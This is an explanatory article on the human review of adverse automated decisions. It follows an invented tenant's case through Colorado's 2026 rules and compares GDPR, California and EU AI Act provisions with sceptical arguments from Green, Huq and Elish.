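# Human review of AI decisions: authority to overturn, access to case data and a 30-day deadline

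## What happens when a person reviews an AI decision

In a human review of an AI decision, a person (the reviewer) re-examines, on request, a decision that an organisation made with the help of an automated system. The review usually follows an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, ends, reduces or worsens something a person applied for or had, such as a job, a home, a loan, a benefit or a medical treatment. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the company that built or supplied it is the developer. The system's output is what it produces about the person affected, such as a score, a rank or a recommendation.

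Many governments have endorsed human review of AI decisions, at least in ethics guidelines. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. These endorsements leave open what the reviewer must be able to do. A demanding version of the right would let the reviewer overturn the decision and see the data in the case, and would require an answer within a set time, such as 30 days.

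### One tenant's case

An invented tenant on a low income rents a flat from a property management company. Her case has eight steps and adapts an example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published that August to implement the state's law on automated decisions.

1. The company collects data. Its system uses several facts about each tenant, including past violations of the rental agreement and two years of rent payments.
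2. The system produces an output, which is that this tenant is unlikely to pay her rent.
3. The company takes a decision. It relies on the output and does not renew her lease.
4. The company sends her a notice. The draft allowed 30 days for this and required specific reasons, so a reference to "internal standards" would not have been enough. If the company relied on a score, it had to tell her the score and the personal data behind it.
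5. The tenant requests a review. She has first asked for her data and found that her record lists several violations without saying how they ended. An investigation had cleared her of some of them. She sends the proof with her request.
6. The company assigns a reviewer. Under the draft this had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did, "whenever feasible".
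7. The reviewer upholds the decision or changes it.
8. The company replies. The draft gave it 45 days from the request, and the reply had to state the result, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to her evidence.

She may lose the flat even if she wins at step 7. If her lease runs out before the review ends, she needs a stay, which suspends the decision's effects until then. The Colorado draft required one "where possible". The company also has to carry out the new decision. The Biden White House, in a now-archived blueprint for automated systems, asked organisations to enter the new decision throughout the system and undo the consequences of the old one. Otherwise the same record could produce the same score at her next renewal.

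The tenant example and the time limits above come from Colorado's August draft. An October redraft changed the standards for reviewers, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The department adopted its rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

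### Before the decision, after it, and in court

A leasing manager could also have read the score before the company sent its letter and decided whether to follow it. The White House blueprint asked for this kind of human involvement before any high-risk decision, such as those in criminal sentencing and medical care. It can stop a mistake before it does harm, but at that point nobody has heard from the tenant, and the manager has no reason to suspect that the record of violations is incomplete. A review on request comes later, when the person affected has seen the reasons and can answer them.

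The difference also has legal consequences. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human "retains full decision authority". If the company had put the tenant's file through a general-purpose chatbot and a manager had kept the final say, she could lose her right to a later review under that presumption because a person had been involved in the original decision.

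A third procedure is an appeal to a court or outside tribunal, which the company does not run. A judge can consider whether the company's whole way of deciding is lawful, but the process is slow. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) describes how Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in spring 2021 and got an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service was a tenant score from SafeRent Solutions. Louis joined a class action alleging that the score discriminated by race and income. A federal judge approved a settlement in November 2024, in which SafeRent admitted no fault. By then Louis had found a flat that cost $200 more in a less desirable area.

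Most of what follows is about review by the deployer at the request of the person affected. This review comes between an earlier check and a later appeal, which matter mainly because they determine what is left for the review to decide.

### Fresh review and checks of the system

At step 7, a reviewer can check that the system ran as designed: the data went in correctly, the software worked, and the decision matches the company's rule. The reviewer can instead decide the case again from the evidence, without deferring to the first decision. Lawyers call this "de novo" review.

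Checking the system would not help the tenant. The software did what its developer built it to do, and running it again would produce the same output because its data do not include how the investigations ended. The Colorado Department of Law reached the same conclusion about its own example. In that example, the reviewer had to consider the documents the tenant sent in.

In the department's second version of the case, the tenant has no violations and has always paid in full and on time. Her data are all correct, but the system still scores her as unlikely to pay. Here it makes sense to check the system first. If the check finds a fault, the company can repair the system and run the decision again. If the company cannot repair it, the draft required a new review of her evidence.

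The first remedy was limited because the draft asked the reviewer only to consider whether the tenant's new evidence changed the outcome. A reviewer can do that while still starting from the score, and may conclude that two cleared violations out of five do not change it enough. In a fresh review, the reviewer asks whether this tenant is likely to pay her rent, without treating the score as the starting point.

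### Four ways a decision can be wrong

Which kind of review will help depends on what went wrong, and there are four possibilities.

The data may be false, for example because another tenant's missed payments ended up in her file. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) found that most tenant screening companies in the United States appear to collect court records automatically and skip the manual checks needed for accuracy. A manual check can cost seven times as much, and companies generally make one only after a dispute or at a landlord's specific request. A reviewer who has the tenant's file and her corrections can usually deal with false data by running the decision again.

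The system may have malfunctioned, as in the second version of the tenant's case. The data are right, but a configuration error, a failed update or some other technical fault has made the output wrong. She can point out that the result makes no sense, but she can hardly prove the fault herself, so someone who understands the system has to inspect it.

A relevant fact may be missing from the system's data. This is the tenant's original complaint. It was also part of Louis's lawsuit, which alleged that the score took no account of her housing voucher, a public subsidy that helps pay the rent. People also give this as a reason for wanting a human to decide. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked participants about human and automated decisions in four scenarios, including prison, job and mortgage decisions. In all four, participants valued human judgment for individual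 circumstances that a data-driven approach might miss. These answers are evidence of what people expect from a human decision-maker, but they don't show whether reviewers actually find the missing facts.

Finally, the rule or threshold may itself be unjustified. Suppose the company refuses to renew the lease of anyone with two violations in two years, whether the violation was a fire hazard or a bicycle in the hallway. The refusal may be indefensible even if the tenant's data are true and complete and the system works. This ground is the easiest for a review to miss. In another of the Colorado draft's examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card because her credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer confirms that the system worked and upholds the refusal, with no duty to look further and without considering whether the threshold is set at the right level. The draft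 did not exclude this ground altogether, because elsewhere it listed "wrong factors" among the problems that could call for a look at further evidence. The shop may also still be liable to the customer under other law for an unlawful process.

A fresh review can address this last ground only if the reviewer is free to depart from the rule. A reviewer who decides again from the evidence but must apply the same two-violation limit will refuse the tenant again.

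### Authority, information and time

Louis's case shows what happens when a reviewer lacks authority. After she was refused, she sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied, "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." Whoever wrote that had useful evidence but lacked the power, or at least the willingness, to act on it. Yet SafeRent later argued in court that it should not be liable, because the landlords and management companies made the final decision. Colorado's statute requires a reviewer with authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026).

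Authority to overturn a decision is of little use if the reviewer sees only the score. If the tenant's reviewer has full power to renew the lease but sees only a single line reading "unlikely to pay", the reviewer has no basis for disagreeing with it. The reviewer needs the system's inputs and output, the underlying documents and whatever the tenant has submitted. To review a suspected malfunction, the reviewer also needs to know how the system should behave, which perhaps only the developer can explain.

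Both depend on deadlines, which can be too long or too short. The August draft allowed the company 30 days to send its notice, up to 45 days to answer the tenant's request for her data, and another 45 days to complete the review. That adds up to as much as 120 days, not counting any time the tenant needs herself. Without a stay, she may have moved out by the time the reviewer agrees with her. Applicants for a new home have even less time. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that a tenant-screening company has 30 days to respond when an applicant disputes a report, by which time the landlord may have let the flat to somebody else.

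A very short limit causes a different problem, because a reviewer with two days may be unable to get the investigation file and will then have little besides the score to go on. People already tend to accept a machine's output even against other evidence (automation bias), and haste gives them another reason to. The White House blueprint called for a standard of timeliness for each system instead of a single number for all, with immediate human help where delay itself does harm, as when a system can withhold someone's wages.

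### Three rights and three positions

Writers use the phrase "right to a human decision" for more than one thing, and *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms. A right to contest lets a person take an AI decision to a human reviewer, as the tenant does. A right to opt out would have let her tell the company, before it scored her, that she wanted a person to decide on her renewal. A right to exclude machines would keep automated systems out of certain decisions entirely, so that no landlord could use one for renewals, whatever the tenant preferred. People in legal debates do not always distinguish these forms. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, for instance, gives "a right not to be subject to automated decision-making" as another name for the right to a human decision, though that wording is on its face closer to opting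 out or exclusion than to contesting a decision afterwards.

All three forms depend on telling a human decision from a machine's, and *The right to human decision* warns that this distinction is not always clear. A manager who signs whatever the score suggests has made a human decision only in a minimal sense. The Colorado draft prohibited automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review at all, in an attempt to keep that stage human.

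People take three broad positions on the right to contest an AI decision. Supporters of a binding right want the law to fix the conditions in advance, so that everyone who asks gets an answer by a set date from a reviewer who has the case file and the power to overturn the decision. A second group holds that human review gives false assurance. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to the protection of dignity. A third group accepts review but wants its depth and timing to depend on the stakes, the cost and the kind of error the person alleges.

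## The case for a binding right with fixed conditions

Supporters of a binding right point out that the company that refused someone also picks and pays the reviewer. The person refused sees only the final letter, so she can't tell whether the reviewer spent an hour on her documents or ten seconds on her score. A law that requires only "human review" allows both, and the quick review costs less. Supporters conclude that the law has to require that the reviewer have the power to change the decision, the knowledge to judge it and protection from a boss who would prefer a different answer.

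In recruitment, human review is sometimes only loosely defined. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that when he asks talent leaders how they govern AI in hiring, they keep saying they have a "human in the loop", meaning that a tool ranks the applicants and a recruiter decides. He writes that most teams have never written down what the recruiter's review consists of. Such a company may sincerely believe it has human review but be unable to show what the review involves. This account is one newsletter writer's impression, not a survey.

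Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made a similar point in an October 2026 comment to Colorado's rule-writers. The comment, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argues that a right to human review "needs more than an invitation to appeal" and that people must also be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. She asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers had considered.

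In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right modelled on due process, the American principle that a government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something from them. They want this right in addition to regulation of whole systems. An audit might find that a tenant-screening score is accurate on average, but that would not help a tenant whom the score misjudges. Kaminski and Urban also distinguish rules from standards. A standard might require a "reasonable" review and leave a court to decide later what that meant, while a rule sets out in advance who reviews the decision and what they must do. Supporters of fixed conditions want rules, partly because a tenant without a lawyer can point to a rule more easily than she can argue about what is reasonable.

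Consumer groups pressed for detailed rules in Colorado. In a joint submission, *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the state's decision to use its rule-making power to protect consumers. By the public hearing in October, where an EPIC lawyer testified, the three groups were asking for stronger rules.

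Supporters claim that review fails without these conditions. More careful staff would not have helped Mary Louis, for instance, as long as her management company could not override the tenant score. Critics can object that a company could meet every condition on paper and still employ a reviewer who agrees with the score each time, but supporters don't claim that the conditions guarantee effective review.

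### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known version of the right. It lets a person who faces certain fully automated decisions obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result, but it does not describe the human who intervenes. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 distinguish human review from a "token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

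Supporters of fixed conditions see two weaknesses in the GDPR. First, the description of the reviewer is in guidelines, which interpret the regulation but do not bind courts. Second, the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by adding a person to the original decision. Token involvement does not count under the guidelines, but somebody then has to establish how much the person did.

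The EU went further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires the staff who oversee and evaluate a platform's automated decisions to have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override a decision. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Without that protection, a reviewer with formal authority may still hesitate to use it for fear of losing her job, since she usually works for the organisation whose decisions she may reverse. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

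The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in the design and use of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither article gives an affected person the right to a review on request. For certain high-risk uses, Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not require anyone to decide her case again.

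### California's test for human involvement

California also lists conditions for a competent human, but uses them to determine whether its rules on automated decisions apply. These rules, part of the state's privacy regulations, take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a system does not count as replacing a human who is properly involved. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

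The rules don't require a business whose staff pass this test to offer a later appeal. Otherwise, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the business must either let people opt out of the automated system or let them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including for some systems that only assess whether an applicant can do a job. Many smaller businesses are also exempt, because the rules cover a company with revenue below roughly $28 million only if it handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year or makes more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

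The test gives a company a reason to put a capable person in charge of the original decision, which supporters of a binding right can welcome. But when the company does so, the applicant loses the later review.

Colorado's act has no general exception for companies that have a human check each output, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The right to review still applies if the output was more than a minimal factor in the decision and affected the result.

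### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado's law is the most detailed of those discussed here. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The act replaced a 2024 act on AI and discrimination that the state had never put into operation. The new act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services.

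The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version the Senate amended eight days before the signing, defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone whom the deployer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must also:

- consider "relevant, available primary evidence"
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
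- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

The reviewer does not get to see source code, model weights or other trade secrets under this definition.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A company can produce a training certificate or a job description that includes the power to override. It is harder to check whether a reviewer "defaulted" to the output, because a reviewer who agrees with the score after reading everything writes the same answer as one who agrees without reading. The bill does not define primary evidence. In the tenant's case it would naturally mean the rent ledger and the letters from the investigations, rather than the score calculated from them. "Available" could mean whatever is already in the file or whatever the company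 could get with a phone call. The bill also requires the companies that supply the systems to give deployers instructions for human review where it applies.

The act also needs a way to tell whether an output influenced a decision at all, since a manager can always claim to have ignored it. Under the state's adopted rules, as quoted by Staney, an output such as a rank, score or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. In the October draft, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the presumption applied when the decision matched the output, and it could hold even for a manager who had interviewed every candidate and read their files.

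The company can rebut the presumption. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists the evidence that counted under the October draft, including whether the decision-maker consulted the output, independently analysed substantial primary evidence and had the expertise and authority to reach a different result. Another factor was whether internal documents told staff to treat the output as authoritative. These questions resemble California's test, but Colorado presumes that the output mattered and requires the company to produce evidence that it did not. Supporters of a binding right consider this difference important because the company, not the applicant, has the files.

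### How the August draft described the reviewer

The statute leaves practical questions open, such as how much training is enough and what counts as real authority inside a company. The Colorado Department of Law, which the state's Attorney General heads, had to write rules before 1 January 2027. It filed its proposal, which included standards for reviewers in Rule 7.7, on 11 August 2026, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

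Under the independence rule, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. This keeps a junior employee from having to correct her own manager, but it does not make the reviewer independent of the company. A regional director could review a leasing manager's decision and have the same interest in filling flats with tenants who seem likely to pay. The words "whenever feasible" weaken the rule further for a small landlord, who may have nobody else to ask.

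The Colorado Department of Law required a reviewer's knowledge of the subject to be in proportion to the type of decision and the harm it did. Someone who reviews the refusal of a shop's credit card could know less about lending than someone who reviews the refusal of a mortgage. Training had to cover accurate and objective decision-making, the information the system takes into account, and enough of the subject for the reviewer to recognise when further evidence would be worth reading. The last requirement is sensible, because a reviewer who doesn't know that landlords keep investigation files won't ask for one.

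The department treated freedom from pressure as part of authority. Under its draft, a reviewer did not have "meaningful authority" if senior managers steered her decisions, and the company had to protect her from retaliation. The draft did not define steering. An order to uphold a particular refusal would surely count, but it is less clear whether a bonus for clearing cases quickly would, or a manager's remark at every meeting that reversals are expensive. The draft covered pressure more broadly than the EU's directive for platform work, but was less precise about the protection. The directive names dismissal and discipline. Colorado's "retaliation" could cover more, but a reviewer would have to guess how much.

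The draft also defined a review as meaningful only if it could change the result, and required the reviewer to choose the type of review with that in mind. This rules out merely rerunning a working system for someone who has complained about a missing fact. Less convincingly, the draft treated a full reversal as an indication that the review had been meaningful. A reversal is reasonable evidence that the reviewer had real power. But if regulators relied on it heavily, a company could earn credit by reversing a few easy cases, and a careful reviewer who upheld a correct refusal would have no comparable evidence that the review was meaningful.

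For everything else, the department relied on reasons and records. The ban on reciting the system's general logic in the reply means that a company cannot send each applicant the same paragraph about how its scores work. For each review it also had to keep:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the times at which the review took place
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including what the person sent in
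- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and main factors
- the result, with a written justification.

An inspector with this record could spot a review of a long file that took less than a minute. A reviewer who left the file open without reading it would be harder to detect, because the draft required a record only of the evidence *available* to the reviewer. Thornhill asked for a record of what the reviewer actually considered, which would have partly solved this problem. The closest requirement in the draft was that the reply to the applicant name the factors the reviewer had considered.

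### What changed in October

The department received more than sixty comments by early September and published an interim draft on 6 October, which moved the reviewer standards to Rule 8. According to Mondaq, the draft kept the main requirements: reviewers must have actual authority over the decision, have suitable knowledge and training, consider the primary evidence and the person's circumstances, and be protected from steering and retaliation.

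The largest change allowed a company to hire an outside reviewer. The company had to remain accountable for the review and could supervise the outside firm's administration and general performance, but the contract had to keep it from influencing individual decisions. Hiring an outside reviewer may help the small landlord with no second manager. But a review firm that reverses too many decisions may lose its contract at renewal, even if nobody mentions a particular case. Supporters of strict conditions would want to know whether "performance" may include the share of decisions the firm reverses.

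The October draft also relaxed, or at least clarified, the wording on AI help. In August the department had said that automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in a review. Mondaq describes the October version as banning such technology from performing the review, while permitting other tools that only summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. The practical difference may be small, because the act's definition of automated decision-making technology already excludes tools that do only these tasks. But a ban on performing a review is narrower than a ban on assisting with one, and the new wording makes it less clear whether a reviewer may look at a second system's score before making up her own mind. Looking at that score first would bring back the influence that the review is supposed to correct.

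Law firms read the October draft's notice requirements differently. Mondaq reports that the department removed the separate duty to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, although the term "principal reasons" remained in several examples. National Law Review says employers' notices must give those reasons. Thornhill's argument about review depends on this point, because a person who does not know why they were refused can ask for a review but has little to tell the reviewer.

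The table compares the conditions in the European, Californian and Colorado texts. Only the GDPR and Colorado rows describe a reviewer who acts at the affected person's request. The other rows describe people who oversee a system or take part in the original decision.

| Law or draft | Power | Knowledge | What the person must examine | Protection from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Change the decision | Competence | All relevant data, including what the applicant adds | None specified |
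| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Disregard or override the output | Competence and training | The output, in light of the system's limits | Support from the deployer, no specific protection |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Override the decision | Competence and training | No list of evidence | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| California, human-involvement test | Make or change the decision | Ability to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | None in the test |
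| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Approve, modify or override the decision | Training and an understanding of the output | Relevant, available primary evidence | None in the definition |
| Colorado, October draft | Approve, modify or override the decision | Training and knowledge of the subject | Primary evidence and individual circumstances | Protection from steering and retaliation |

Nearly all of these texts require reviewers to have both power and competence. They differ most in how they treat pressure on reviewers, which only the Platform Work Directive and Colorado's drafts address directly. This gap is important if supporters are right that reviews become token because the company has an interest in the result.

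### The tenant's review under these rules

The tenant whose lease the property company would not renew has a fairly strong position under Colorado's standards, because the company relied on the score and cannot easily argue that the score had no influence. Even if a leasing manager had also interviewed her, the October draft would have presumed that the score mattered and required the company to show what else the manager had looked at.

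The leasing manager would review his own decision only if the company had no one else suitable. If the regional director reviews it instead, she must be able to renew the lease herself, and nobody above her may tell her to uphold the refusal. She needs to know enough about the score to see what the tenant's letters add to it, and she can then ask what reasons remain for refusing renewal. She may not hand the question to another scoring system, but she may use a tool to translate one of the letters. If she still decides against the tenant, she must give reasons that address the letters.

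The conditions secure a review, but the director could meet all of them and still decide against the tenant because she thinks the remaining violations are serious. The company could not send the reply that Mary Louis received, because a company whose staff "cannot override the outcome" would fail the first condition in the definition. However, the act requires the company to provide the review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable".

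In California the same tenant might have no appeal. If the property company is small enough, the rules on automated decisions don't cover it. If it is large and its leasing manager merely followed the score, it would have to offer her an opt-out or a human appeal, unless an exception applied. But if the manager understood the score, studied the rest of her file and had the power to renew her lease, the rules wouldn't apply, even though he didn't know she had been cleared and her file didn't include that fact.

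Colorado has its own gaps in coverage. In its October cover letter, the department said the act does not apply to state and local governments, Mondaq reports, although it encouraged them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. On that reading, a tenant of a city housing authority could not demand a review under the act, even though public benefits are among the areas it covers. Organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals and health insurers, are generally exempt too. The right is therefore strongest for jobs, private housing and loans, and much weaker for public benefits and medical treatment.

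### Who enforces the right, and the xAI lawsuit

A right with fixed conditions also needs someone who can enforce them. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the act. A tenant who receives a token review can complain to the state but cannot sue the company under the act, though she may still have a claim under other laws, such as discrimination law. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the Attorney General must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. According to National Law Review, knowing or repeated violations are an exception.

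The department also promised in its October cover letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026) quotes this promise in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. He objects that it does not bind future enforcement and leaves these violations undefined, so businesses have nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or a grace period, or staged dates.

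Crenshaw and the consumer advocates who object to vague review duties both want the other side's obligations, or the state's, defined precisely enough to rely on. The Chamber also wanted the state to write its enforcement policy into the rules and publish an estimate of compliance costs. A serious case for a binding right has to address those costs, because training, independence and record-keeping all take staff time.

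According to National Law Review, the rules that the department adopted on 19 November keep the right to human review and require a company that declines a review as commercially unreasonable to support its position with specific evidence. The department asked the Attorney General for a formal opinion on the rules. They then go to the Secretary of State and become final 20 days after publication. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

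A federal lawsuit against the act by xAI, an AI developer, may delay enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes the case, *xAI v. Weiser*, as of 27 November. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the act, and it may amend its complaint if necessary. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on the company's motion. The law firm notes that xAI may not file a motion, and advises businesses to keep preparing. If xAI does file, Colorado companies could owe people a meaningful review from 1 January before the Attorney General, the only official who can enforce that duty, is allowed to do so.

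## The case that human review gives false assurance

Sceptics expect many wrong decisions to survive review even if xAI's lawsuit fails, Colorado enforces its act, and every company appoints a trained reviewer with real power over the decision. They argue that people judge a system's output poorly, so reviewers will miss mistakes and add new ones. They also think the promise of a review makes it easier for organisations to adopt bad systems and gives them someone to blame afterwards.

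### What oversight policies ask of people

Policies that require human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the term, but together they suggest that the overseer must be able to override the output, understand how the system works and weigh all the relevant information. Colorado's act contains similar requirements.

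Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, doubts that any of these safeguards helps. Officials in high-stakes settings can usually override the algorithm already, and they often do it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges have overridden recommendations to release defendants, and more people have ended up in detention. Explanations can make people trust an output more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Green also thinks the reviewer's job is badly conceived, because an agency buys a system that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

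Green finds the same confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it may never change a sentence, and that the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain if it does.

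Most of this evidence concerns officials who see a system's output while making the original decision. The tenant's reviewer comes later and has her letters, which the system never had. Green discusses review on request more briefly. He objects that people must ask for it after the harm has happened, that many lack the means or knowledge to ask, and that a remedy can be slow. These objections apply to the tenant. He also claims that the reviewer is unlikely to decide better than the system, but this is less certain when the person brings new evidence. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

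Green's second objection is that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. After the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as a "second opinion" that a person had to check. Green shows that agencies use human oversight to defend their systems. It is harder to show that they would have abandoned the systems without it, although the Wisconsin court made judges' discretion a condition of using COMPAS.

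### How a reviewer can add errors

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, starts from a case much like the tenant's. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the story troubling but denies that it justifies a general right to a human reviewer. He wants to count all the wrong decisions a procedure produces, including the reviewer's.

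A reviewer who reduces errors when a system is often wrong can increase them when the system is more accurate. In an invented example, a system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 ask for a review. The reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong refusals but also reverses one in ten of the 900 correct ones. That adds 90 mistakes, so errors rise from 100 to 130. If the system had wrongly refused 400 people, the same reviewer would have corrected 240 of those refusals and added 60 mistakes, and errors would have fallen from 400 to 220.

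This way of counting treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A landlord who renews the wrong lease may lose some months' rent, while a tenant wrongly refused renewal loses her home. In the first example, the review removes 60 wrong refusals but adds 90 wrong approvals. Anyone who thinks a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong approval would still choose the review. However, Huq warns against ignoring the harm from wrong approvals. A wrong reversal in a bail case can lead to a violent crime, and a benefit paid to the wrong person is money that someone needier could have had.

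Huq doubts that the law could limit these mistakes by offering a review only to people whom the system has refused. Those who appeal will include not only Catherine Taylors but also people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, whom the system refused correctly. He expects money and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell an honest account from an invented one.

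He cites American sentencing as evidence. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding a scoring tool. The probation studies are more relevant to human review because they compare predictions with what happened. A difference between two judges' sentences does not show which judge was wrong, and neither judge was looking at new evidence sent in by the defendant to correct a score.

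Huq also thinks review adds little because the law often lists in advance the facts that count, in which case a person gains nothing by pointing to some other fact. This applies to a claimant who wants an exception, but not to the tenant. The company's decision already takes violations into account, and her letters show that the company has them wrong.

Green worries both that reviewers will defer to the output and that they will override it for bad reasons. In 2020 Huq saw no strong evidence of automation bias with machine-learning systems, and he worried mainly about overriding. The difference matters for the remedy, because telling reviewers to be more independent may reduce deference but make bad overrides more common.

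Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The system making it must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his argument as a case for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. But industry standards can be low. Given the missing manual checks the CFPB found in tenant screening, a score could meet the common standard and still be based on two tenants' mixed-up records.

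Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, but they don't share the hopes for machines. They argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. On that view, a landlord using a better-calibrated system still would not know whether a violation was a fire hazard or a bicycle in the hallway.

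### The reviewer as the person to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest a failing system can absorb the blame for the failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that human error was primarily to blame. Elish accepts that the operators'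 actions made the accident worse, but she argues that they got most of the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

Green describes a case closer to decisions about individuals, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the three companies that produced the system blamed the officers. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology, though he had also said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put the system into use.

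A person who reviews decisions about tenants could end up in the same position as the detective. If a reviewer had signed each refusal, SafeRent could have pointed to the signatures when it blamed the landlords in court. The Colorado draft required companies to record the reviewer's identity, which helps an inspector but also identifies someone the company could blame.

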